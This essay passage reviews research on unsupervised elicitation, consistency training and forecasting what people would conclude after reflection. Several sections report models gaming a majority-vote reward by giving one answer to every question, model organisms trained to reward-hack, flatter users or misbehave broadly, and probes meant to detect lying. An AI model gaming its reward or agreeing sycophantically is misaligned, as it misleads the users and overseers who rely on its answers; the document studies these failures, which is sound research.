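*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set at once. ICM's score is closely related. In one of the paper's examples, about the sauces people put on burgers and dip their fries in, 30% of people use mayonnaise for both. The other 70% never use mayonnaise. Half of them put mustard on their burgers, and half put on something else. Whatever they put on their burgers, half of them dip their fries in ketchup and half in something else.

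For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 0.35 to 0.30. For fries alone, ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise by the same margin. But the probability of mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries together is only 0.175, while the probability of mayonnaise on both is 0.30. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise for both, even though another sauce is more likely for each food alone.

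This preference for answers that go together can help greatly when the answers concern a subject with a structure of its own. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. They then scored both with a tiny model that could not have solved the problems. The tiny model assigned higher probabilities to the wrong solutions when it scored each solution alone. But the honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than the wrong ones did, and a score based on this difference separated the two kinds much better.

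They also prove a bound on how inaccurate the result can be when a search like this is combined with some correct labels. The bound is strongest when the model's expectations are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. It covers the worst case, and they warn that another method might do better on typical problems. For mathematics, the expectations of a model trained on a great deal of correct mathematics may be close enough. The theorem doesn't help if the model's expectations come from the wrong source, as happened with the poems.

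### When something else stands out more

People can check answers in mathematics, but these methods are intended for questions that people cannot check. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test questions are too easy, partly because they have no feature more salient than truth. They built harder tests. Because ICM takes a lot of compute, they used a substitute that needs less, which labels examples repeatedly and shows the model its previous labels each time. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared simple alternatives to ICM in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* and found that this substitute's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

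In the first test, the model had to choose the better of two solutions to a maths problem, one right and one wrong. The altered version of the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This is a cue for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. It lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it was the most salient of the three distractions.

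The second test used LIAR, a collection of statements by politicians and others that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has rated. Each statement had a label for its political leaning, which was unrelated to whether it was true. The methods sorted the statements by politics when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly all of them still did so when the prompt was about whether it was factually correct. Similarly, when the prompt was about whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

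The LIAR example is closer to a mistake someone might really make than the banana example, because nobody planted the political leaning in the statements and the prompt was clearly about something else.

For the third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. These normative claims served as questions without a definite answer, so a good method would give them scores in the middle and save its high and low scores for the mathematics. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the mathematics. A figure near 100% would be ideal, and 50% would mean that the scores for politics were spread out just like those for mathematics. Every method without labels from the task itself came in below 60%, including some that judged the maths solutions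 well. (The mixture was artificial, and some methods simply learned to tell the two kinds of text apart.)

The CCS loss encourages this overconfidence. Suppose the best forecast is a 0.60 chance that most UK adults would back a ban on factory farming after a week's discussion. A probe that gives 0.60 to "Yes" and 0.40 to "No" passes the negation check but incurs a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 for lack of confidence. A probe that gives 1 and 0 has zero loss, as does one that gives 0 and 1.

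### Ensembles and easy examples

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible remedies. One was to combine 128 or 256 different probes, in the hope that truth would be among the features they found even if it was not the most salient. Only this approach did better on LIAR, where combinations of probes based on the main directions of variation in the activations avoided picking up politics instead of truth. But the combinations still failed in other tests. One version counted each probe's vote for or against an answer depending on whether the probe usually agreed with the others, so a distracting feature that affected most of the probes could still determine the result.

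The other remedy was to add easier labelled examples, such as statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers trained some probes on these examples alone and others on the examples and the CCS loss together. In some combinations, they gave more weight to the probes that did well on the easy examples. These methods helped in some cases, but none worked reliably across the three challenges. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise warn that training on easy examples works poorly if the hard ones are different enough.

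Labels also can't distinguish between two features that fit them equally well. Suppose that in every labelled example, the true statement is also the one the model was told to make. A probe can then learn to detect obedience instead of truth and still get every example right. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found signs that some earlier probes had done this. Probes trained on examples that separated truth from obedience did much better when a model was playing a character with false beliefs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training on both honest and deceptive examples when both are available.

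### What the search would return for values

Someone could use ICM to predict considered values by giving it hundreds of claims of the form "After very long reflection, most people would endorse this". ICM would produce labels that support one another. Whether those labels matched what people would endorse after reflection would depend on where the model's expectations came from.

Suppose that 30% of the people who wrote a model's training text want to ban factory farms, fur, zoos and angling, all for the same reasons. The other 70% make up their minds about each ban separately, and back each one with a probability of 0.2. Each ban then has the support of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44% of the writers. Suppose also that the model's expectations about considered opinion simply follow what these people wrote. Asked about each ban separately, it would predict that people would reject all four. But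 the most probable set of four answers is the opposite:

- yes to all four: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2⁴ = 0.301;
- no to all four: 0.70 × 0.8⁴ = 0.287.

With ten bans instead of four, the figures are 0.300 and 0.075. ICM's measure also favours accepting the bans, because a tenth yes is almost certain after nine yes answers, while a tenth no after nine no answers has a probability of only 0.80. The search would return this answer whether or not long reflection would lead people to accept all the bans, because one group of writers is large and easy to predict.

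A search without labels favors outlooks that have a name, a literature and a standard position on every question. Someone like Maria, who weighs the suffering of pigs against the livelihoods of farmers case by case, gives answers that are harder to predict from one another. If value pluralists are right that people's values don't form a system, the search is biased against the kind of values people have. Qiu and colleagues compare the result to a reflective equilibrium. It may well be one, but Maria or the public might reach a different one.

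In a first attempt to apply ICM to morality, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used it with four base models to label everyday moral judgments. On a sample from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the crowdsourced judgments that Delphi learned from, the labels from every base model were at least 81% accurate and beat the corresponding chat model's answers. On a second benchmark, one small model's accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 67% to 96%, though it reached only 60% on the utilitarian task of judging which of two situations was more pleasant.

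"Accurate" here means agreeing with the crowd workers. The Norm Bank is meant to record what its participants thought, not to set a standard of what is right. The workers who wrote the second benchmark's short scenarios were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. So the study is good evidence that ICM can recover moral opinions that are common in the training text. If reflection would change some of those opinions, a model that correctly predicted the change would score lower on this test.

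Explicitly asking for considered opinions may not be enough to get them. The prompts for LIAR asked for factual correctness, but most methods found answers that tracked politics instead. Similarly, a prompt about long reflection might produce what people think now, or what the most prolific writers think. Opinion polls could supply the labelled easy examples, but on questions where people's present and considered views agree, the labels fit both, so the search could still find either. Only questions on which reflection changed people's minds would separate the two, and so far such examples come from a few days of discussion at most.

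## What happens when a model is trained to be consistent?

Consistency training rewards a model for giving answers that agree with each other, without anyone supplying the correct ones. It changes the model, whereas a search without labels picks out answers the model already contains. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues compared, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, and Andrews and Sarkar found the same with newer models. Training a model to be more consistent might therefore also make it more accurate.

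But nobody had trained those models to pass those checks. Knowing a subject makes a model both consistent and accurate, so a model's consistency is some evidence that it knows the subject. Training can raise consistency in many ways, and learning more about the subject is seldom the easiest. This is a Goodhart effect, in which optimising a measure weakens its link to the goal. A witness who tells the same story twice, a month apart, probably remembers something, but if a lawyer has coached her until her accounts match, the match shows only that the coaching worked. ArbitrageForecaster had already made a model's forecasts more consistent by adjusting them without retraining the model, but this did not make them reliably more accurate.

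### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest form of consistency training uses voting. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Each sample that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then makes the rewarded answer more likely, and the process repeats.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a maths question in 40% of its samples and the right answer in 35%, with the other 25% spread evenly over five more wrong answers. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of the leading answer relative to the rest. (Real training takes much smaller steps. With 32 samples, the second answer would also win about a third of the early votes, but on average the push favours the leader.)

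| Rounds of training | Leading answer | Second answer | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 56% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 72% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 91% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The model's accuracy on this question falls from 35% to almost 0%. If the right answer had started with 40% and the wrong one with 35%, accuracy would have risen from 40% to almost 100%. The last column is the same in both cases.

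The overall effect on accuracy depends on how often the right answer is the model's most common answer before training. Take a hundred questions with these shares. If the right answer is the most common one on 70 of them, training raises accuracy from 38.5% to 70%, though taking a vote among the original model's samples would also give 70%. If it is the most common on only 30, accuracy falls from 36.5% to 30%. A model's answers usually vary more on questions it is likely to get wrong, so disagreement among samples is a useful warning. Training removes that warning in both cases, because the samples then agree on all hundred questions.

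Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the general result as a proposition. If the reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other, training drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer to 1, and it does so whether or not that answer is right. (Strictly, the usual training objective also penalises a model for moving away from its original version, which would hold the probability slightly below 1. The penalty is often too small to matter.)

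Unlike maths questions, many forecasting questions have no answer that deserves a probability of 1. Suppose the best available forecast is a 0.60 chance that most UK adults would back a ban on factory farming after a week's discussion, and a model says yes in 60% of its samples. Read as a probability, that share already matches the best forecast. Majority training would make the model say yes every time, which would worsen its expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40, even though yes was the likelier answer.

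### One answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model specialised in mathematics. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the majority's final answer served as the answer key. The researchers measured progress on competition problems outside the training sets.

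Training the model to be consistent made it about twice as accurate at its peak, whichever of three training sets it used. On two of them, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. The third set, DAPO, was harder and had more than 17,000 problems. On that set, the model kept up for the first 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

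The reward jumped as the accuracy fell. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, so its samples agreed nearly perfectly. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the model had suddenly improved.

This is worse than what happened in the table, where each question kept its own leading answer and the model stayed right wherever the majority had been right, but it follows from the same reward. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum score, because the reward doesn't require different questions to have different answers. They suspect that a model is more likely to find this shortcut when the problems are hard, since learning to solve them is then a harder way to reach agreement. The model also collapsed on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through it.

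The model did not collapse when it trained on only the 30 problems of a single competition. It settled on one answer for each problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all the samples for a problem agree, the reward no longer pushes the model to change, whereas a large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the samples could agree more.

### Keeping the other answers alive

Researchers often try to prevent collapse by adding exploration, which is anything in training that keeps a model's answers spread out. Hwang and Hwang (2026) work out how much is needed in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* In their simplest case, a question has n possible answers, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample matches it, and exploration of strength c pushes the answers' probabilities towards being equal.

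- If c is below 1/n, the model almost always ends up committed to whichever answer led at the start.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving every answer the same probability.
- In between, either can happen, depending on where the model starts.

For ten possible answers, the two limits are 0.10 and about 0.28. The second answer does not overtake the first at any strength. Hwang and Hwang prove this for any exploration that treats all answers alike, so a right answer that starts at 35% stays behind a wrong one that starts at 40%. The proof covers a single question in isolation. In a real model, training on one question affects others, and in one of their experiments the leading answer changed for some questions.

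Another kind of exploration pays a bonus for rare answers, and a short calculation gives the amount required. Take a group of G samples in which all but one agree. Each of the majority gets the reward of 1, and the odd one out gets 0. If each sample also gets a bonus of −c × ln(its answer's share of the group), the odd one out comes out ahead by

c × ln(G) − c × ln(G/(G − 1)) − 1 = c × ln(G − 1) − 1.

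This is positive only if c is greater than 1/ln(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight. A smaller bonus lets the majority take over completely. (GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. A bonus added after that division has to be two to three times as large.)

Hwang and Hwang tested this with a small maths model on 128 problems. They chose the problems so that the most common initial answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps, between 66% and 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer without the bonus, compared with at most 2% with a bonus of 0.6.

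The effect on accuracy was mixed. Plain majority training raised the accuracy of a single answer from 35.4% to 48.1%, while training with the bonus raised it only to 36.5%. But at least one of 32 samples was right for 71.0% of the problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1% without it. That matters if someone has another way to recognise a right answer. When a separate model trained to grade reasoning chose the best of 32 new samples, its choice was right 56.9% of the time with the bonus and 52.6% without. Its choice was right more often, 60.3% of the time, when the samples came from the original model, which had neither kind of consistency training.

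### Seven methods on misbehaving models

Majority voting is only one way to train for consistency, and maths problems are a narrow test. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, ran the broadest study so far, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They worked with 108 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. The organisms came from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each had one of four faults.

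Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on material such as risky financial advice. The sycophantic models were trained on examples in which the model agreed with a user who had correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They went on to agree with users who were wrong. The fourth fault was reliance on a spurious correlation, such as rating a restaurant by whether the review mentioned its ambiance.

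Africa and Mani then applied seven methods:

- self-confidence, which trains on whichever of three answers the model itself found most probable;
- diverse decoding, which produces answers in several ways and lets a separate small model choose one;
- multi-view consistency, which keeps an answer only if it matches the one the model gives in another format;
- self-refinement, in which the model improves its own draft and learns from the result;
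- self-rewarding, in which it grades its own answer and learns from the answer and grade together;
- bias-augmented consistency training, which teaches it to answer a prompt containing a misleading cue as it answered the same prompt without the cue;
- activation consistency training, which does the same for the model's internal activity instead of its words.

These have less in common than the name suggests. Self-rewarding, for instance, doesn't compare two answers at all.

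The table shows how often each fault became less frequent and the average change in its frequency, in percentage points, for the last two methods. The final column shows a control in which a model learned from its own answers, one per prompt, with no scoring or selection.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Activation consistency | Bias-augmented | Self-training control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
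| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 | – |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

So reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, sycophancy mostly rose, and reliance on the spurious correlation went either way. (Africa and Mani report 602 runs. That total counts 80 for the last two methods, whose own results list 160, which would make it 682.)

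Their explanation is that consistency training weakens behaviour that changes from one prompt to the next and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacks varied widely. When a small and a large model produced training answers for the same prompts, those answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

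In the control, where a model simply learned from its own answers, reward hacking fell in 70% of runs. That is about as often as with the first five methods, so consistency may have contributed little to those improvements. The last two methods reduced reward hacking far more than the control did. Sycophancy did not rise in the control, which suggests that choosing or revising answers increases it. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference from the control was statistically clear only for multi-view consistency. Sycophancy also rose when a separate reward model chose the answers, which is not a consistency method.

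Two further results limit how far the findings extend. In the Llama 3.1 family, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base models but changed by −0.2 in instruction-tuned versions. In the largest models, with 70 billion parameters, emergent misalignment disappeared, but reward hacking, which usually fell in smaller models, increased. Africa and Mani call the 70-billion-parameter results exploratory because they ran each condition only once.

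The models also complied more with harmful requests after consistency training. Their average compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who measured only the fault that had decreased would have missed this increase.

None of the model organisms had a biased view of what people would conclude after long reflection. But a uniform drift in that view would resemble the study's sycophancy more than its reward hacking, because it would push every answer the same way however a tester worded the question. If a fault's stability decides the outcome, consistency training should make such a bias harder to remove, though four faults are too few to establish that it does.

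### The case for consistency training

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for much more consistency training in *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*. They point out that ordinary training judges one answer at a time, so it can miss contradictions between answers. For example, if one user asks a model to confirm that the flavouring MSG is harmless and another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful, the model might agree with both. Each reply may look acceptable by itself, so the fault shows only when someone compares them.

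Comparing answers is also easier than producing correct ones. A person who knows nothing about MSG can see that the two replies conflict, and so can a language model acting as a judge. Pres and colleagues think one kind of training could address many separate problems, including sycophancy, social bias and misleading explanations.

Consistency also helps new information spread to a model's related beliefs. If a model accepts that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, it should stop accepting claims that contradict this. Similarly, consistency training might teach a model to revise its related forecasts after it learns the outcome of an assembly on factory farming. However, the training would spread false beliefs just as efficiently.

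Pres and colleagues accept that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless. They therefore suggest combining the two kinds of training, so that the model maximises

usual training objective + λ × consistency score,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. A model that gave the same answer to every maths problem would do badly on the first term. For forecasts of very long reflection, however, the usual objective contains no correct answers. It can penalise nonsense, but it may reward a fluent, biased forecast as highly as an accurate one. One of their own applications shows the difficulty. To train a model to state how likely it is to be right, they need to know how often it *is* right, and they note that the model cannot supply this itself.

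Consistency training has worked against sycophancy in models that start out well behaved. Irpan and colleagues, who introduced activation consistency training in 2025, applied it to ordinary aligned models, and Africa and Mani use this to explain why their own result was different. An ordinary model usually answers well when the prompt contains no misleading cue, so training it to answer the same way when there is one spreads good behaviour. The sycophantic organisms often misbehaved even without the cue. (This may not be the whole explanation, because a plain request for a common divisor contains no opinion to agree with.)

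The method depends on the developer knowing which of two conflicting answers to keep. That is a fairly safe assumption with sycophancy, because a user's guess doesn't change the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. But if a model forecasts a 0.60 chance of majority support for a ban under one wording and 0.45 under another, nobody knows which forecast should replace the other.

An earlier experiment drew on the idea of reflective equilibrium. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) proposed that language models contradict themselves because they average over writers who are each consistent. Suppose three people rank animals from most to least in need of protection. The first ranks them pigs, hens, cows; the second hens, cows, pigs; and the third cows, pigs, hens. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people put pigs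 above hens, two put hens above cows, and two put cows above pigs. A model that adopts the majority view on each pair will therefore have a circular ranking.

Betz and Richardson built small artificial societies of such writers, each with a consistent ranking, and trained models on the texts they produced. As expected, the models inherited contradictions of this kind. The researchers then repeatedly had each model write out what followed from a few of its beliefs and trained it on that text. In one group of societies, the share of tested triples that broke the rules of ranking fell from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. The beliefs also changed less and less, as they should if the model is approaching an equilibrium.

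This is good evidence that a model can remove contradictions by working through the consequences of its existing beliefs. Betz and Richardson regard the final beliefs as better, but the experiment measured their coherence and had no correct ranking to compare them with. In the example, the model could remove the circle by adopting any one of the three people's rankings, each of which keeps two of the three majority opinions. Consistency gives no reason to choose one over another. If the model's task were to report the society's opinions, adopting any of these rankings would make it less accurate, because two thirds of the people hold each opinion in the circle. To predict what the three would conclude after talking to one another, the model would need some information about how they respond to arguments.

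### Can better training or better checks prevent this?

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies for collapse. The first was to stop training before it happened. They held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their correct answers, and these were enough to show when accuracy peaked. The peak came at nearly the same point in training on several test sets. All of these sets tested mathematics, though, and a model's forecasts of long reflection could start to deteriorate much earlier than answers that people can check.

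The other two remedies changed what the model learned from. One used the original model's majority answers as a fixed answer key, so the key could not drift along with the model. The other trained the model only on the easiest third of the problems, which the researchers identified without correct answers by choosing those with the largest majorities. Both delayed or prevented the collapse in which the model gives every problem the same answer. Neither helps with a question the original majority got wrong, and a fixed key preserves the mistake. Choosing questions by the size of the majority could make results worse on questions about values, since a model with a strong general outlook may agree with itself most where that outlook leads to wrong answers.

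Zhang and colleagues replaced the vote with a reward for answers that the model's reasoning steps point to early and steadily, because they found that correct solutions tend to follow this pattern while incorrect ones tend to waver. In their tests, the method was less prone to collapse than voting and about as accurate as training on correct answers. But steadiness is another internal sign of correctness, and people can check it against correct answers in mathematics but not in forecasts of reflection. A model that already leans towards a ban might produce reasoning that points to one early and steadily.

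The remaining possibility is to improve the checks. Using a wide variety of them does close off some shortcuts. A model trained only on the checks that an answer of 0.5 always passes could learn to say 0.5 to everything, and adding the conditional probability check would stop it. A wider set still leaves room for empty answers. A model that gives every possible outcome the same probability satisfies all the rules of probability. For the checks based on reflection there is an even simpler solution, which is to predict that reflection changes nothing:

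R(t, x) = x.

Predicted support for the ban is then 56% today, after a week and after a thousand years. Predicting in stages gives the same result as predicting all at once, and repeating the reflection changes nothing. If training used only these checks, this model would get a perfect score.

Choosing checks at random would make it harder for a model to learn which questions a tester will compare. It might also make the model's coherence less fragile, so that an irrelevant remark about coffee no longer disturbs it. In an adversarial check, a second model searches for the questions on which the first contradicts itself most. Pres and colleagues expect a rich set of constraints to make deception harder to sustain, which is plausible for a model that tells different people different things. But a coherent model has zero penalty on every check, however the checks are chosen. A model with uniform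 drift would therefore pass, and the penalty would not correct it.

Harder checks can also make a model less accurate if some of them are invalid. The order in which people hear about the pigs and the farmers can affect how many back the ban, so training a model to give one figure for both orders could make a correct model wrong. An adversary that searches for the largest apparent contradictions is especially likely to find pairs of questions like this, because a correct model answers them differently.

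## What outside evidence can expose a coherent error?

An anchor is evidence about the correct answer that does not come from the model under test, so it can reveal errors that consistency checks miss. Polls and citizens' assemblies provide anchors for shallow reflection. Nobody has an anchor for very long reflection, so testing predictions about it depends heavily on how well the anchors for shallow reflection generalize.

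### How many real answers it takes

Suppose a model's forecasts are 10 percentage points too high on average. The number of yes-or-no outcomes a tester needs in order to notice is about

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where p is the share of outcomes that turn out yes and d is the size of the bias. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a bias that is really there. With p near 0.5 and d = 0.10, this comes to 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 196. A bias of 20 points takes only 49 outcomes, and one of 5 points takes 784.

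Those 196 outcomes could be answers from 196 people to one question, which would show whether the model's percentage for that question is wrong. They could also be the results of 196 different claims, which would show whether the model's percentages are too high or too low on average across a subject. By the same formula, answers from the 31 members of the Danish assembly on pig farming could reliably reveal an error only if it was at least 25 percentage points.

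The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent, but the earlier hundred claims about animals were not. If the outcomes have a correlation of just 0.05, the earlier formula for correlated models implies that, however many there are, they give no more information than 1/0.05 = 20 independent ones. Twenty independent outcomes can reliably reveal only a bias of 31 points or more.

Once a tester has measured a model's bias, she can subtract it. Suppose a model forecasts the results of a thousand possible week-long assemblies and predicts 70% support on average. Fifty of the assemblies then meet. The model had predicted an average of 72% for those fifty, but actual support averaged 60%. The corrected estimate for the whole thousand is 70 − (72 − 60) = 58%. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference.

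Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that the method uses real answers to remove the predictions' average error, even if the predictions are badly biased. How much the predictions improve precision depends on how well they track the way real answers vary from person to person. If that correlation is ρ, even unlimited predictions reduce the variance by a fraction of at most ρ². With a correlation of 0.2, an estimate from 100 people's answers plus any number of predictions is at most about as precise as one from 104 people's answers alone.

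The correction also assumes that the model errs in the same way on untested questions as on tested ones. Wang and colleagues applied a correction from one group of respondents to another that had never answered the questions. They note that they could not establish its accuracy for the second group because they had nothing to compare the result with. Subtracting 12 points from a forecast of very long reflection because the model was 12 points too high about week-long assemblies would be a larger extrapolation of the same kind.

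### Predicted opinions compared with real ones

A model might forecast people's opinions by reporting its own answers. Such forecasts could be perfectly coherent, but they would all be biased towards those answers. People similarly overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, looked for this effect in four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They told each model which option it had chosen in a short story and asked what share of the public would agree. Claude estimated that 60% of people would prefer to write a term paper alone when told it had chosen to do so, but only 40% when told it had chosen to write one in a group. This 20-point gap is close to the 21.5 points that psychologists found in people in 1977. Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories,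 though usually more weakly than people did.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), models answered "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Do you think most people would agree?" the same way about 90% of the time. An accurate model would often do that too, because most people accept many commonsense statements. But this pattern would be harmful in a predictor of reflection, and we need answers from real people to distinguish a correct forecast from a projection of the model's own view.

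Having a model reflect is no substitute for finding out what people would think after reflection. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for their opinions on 20 topics, first directly, then with reasoning before the answer, and then with a chance to reconsider. Reasoning and reconsidering did little to make the models more neutral or consistent, and most favoured progressive and collectivist positions throughout. The study did not test whether people would move the same way after long reflection.

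The largest comparison with real individuals used digital twins, which are models given a person's earlier answers and prompted to respond as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then asked 1,784 of those people and their twins new questions, covering 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged 0.20. The earlier answers barely improved accuracy. On a scale where random answers scored 0.629 and perfect ones would score 1, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734.

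The twins' average answer differed reliably from the people's average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. Some of these differences had a common direction, with the twins more inclined to trust other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average is about as accurate as the average of ten real people.

A model can also get the average right without predicting individuals well. Wang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier set of twins using a classic experiment on framing, the effect of a choice's wording on what people choose. The twins showed an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 in people, but the correlation between people and their own twins within each version of the wording was 0.003. Jia and Sharma (2026) report a similar split in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate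 Human Survey Findings?*. They tested personas on later answers from the same survey panel members, and the personas predicted the distribution of answers better than they predicted individuals' answers or how a person's answers fit together. That last weakness would matter a good deal for predicting Maria, because her reflection starts from how her views on pigs, pets and farmers fit together.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to estimate what people in 125 countries believe about their compatriots' willingness to give money for the climate. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about 5 points on average, making it about as accurate as a regression fitted to the survey data. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by 13 to 15 points. Errors were larger in poorer countries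 and in those where fewer people use the internet.

The same study shows that an anchor doesn't help every model. When Powdthavee and Geiger supplied the actual share of people in each country who were willing to give, Claude's average error fell from 7.6 points to 5.4. GPT-4o mini gave the new figure too much weight, and its error rose from 9.0 to 13.8. A tester who supplies a model with assembly results therefore needs to hold some back to check whether the others improve its predictions.

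### Predicted changes of mind

A predictor of reflection has to forecast how views change, which is harder than predicting present opinion. Two recent studies have compared models with real deliberation on this task.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 US voters read balanced briefings and discussed policy. They gave five models the participants' demographic profiles and the briefings, and had the models answer the survey questions before and after. The table shows the average change on five questions about the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10. A negative number means less hostility.

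| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

One model got the direction wrong, one predicted almost no change, and three predicted a change five to seven times too large. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, getting the direction wrong on 12 of 47 questions, compared with 4 of the 5 about the other party. Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with articles on gardening, chess and the history of pasta. Both models they tested this way predicted that hostility would fall by 0.75, more than three times the fall that the whole event produced in people.

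The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the participants also talked to one another and questioned experts. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated more of this process in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after studying the arguments, and 59.2% after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real survey records, gave them summaries of both sides, and had them debate in groups of six. They did this with six models, including the recent GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5.

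The agents' initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% across the models. After the debates it ranged from 31% to 49%, so all six models ended with a majority for halting, whereas the real panel had a clear majority for resuming. Anyone who treated the six models' agreement as confirmation would have been confident in the wrong result. The debates had little effect, since agents that never saw one another's arguments ended within 9 points of those that did.

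When asked directly, without playing a citizen, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming. A tester who compared these answers with the simulated result would have found a contradiction. But the models could give the outcome only because it had already happened, so this check can't be used for the results of future reflection.

Language models can also overestimate how often discussion leads people to agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent the answer that one participant had held beforehand. Among groups where everyone had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups, or 96% when the model reasoned step by step. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters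 and numbers with neutral words, the simulated groups that reasoned step by step still agreed almost every time, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

The most encouraging result comes from a smaller task. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK to read three online comments on each of three topics and give their views before and after. When the models were given a person's real starting view, five of six showed no detectable bias in either direction overall, though some errors had cancelled out and reappeared when the researchers looked at each topic separately. When the models had to predict the starting view as well, all six failed.

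Models have been tested on predicting opinion change, and they did badly in the two tests that used real deliberation. In both, the models played individual participants. A model that forecast the average shift instead might do better, and registering its forecasts before an assembly meets would show whether it did. The deliberation in these tests lasted days, and no comparable test exists for months or years of reflection.

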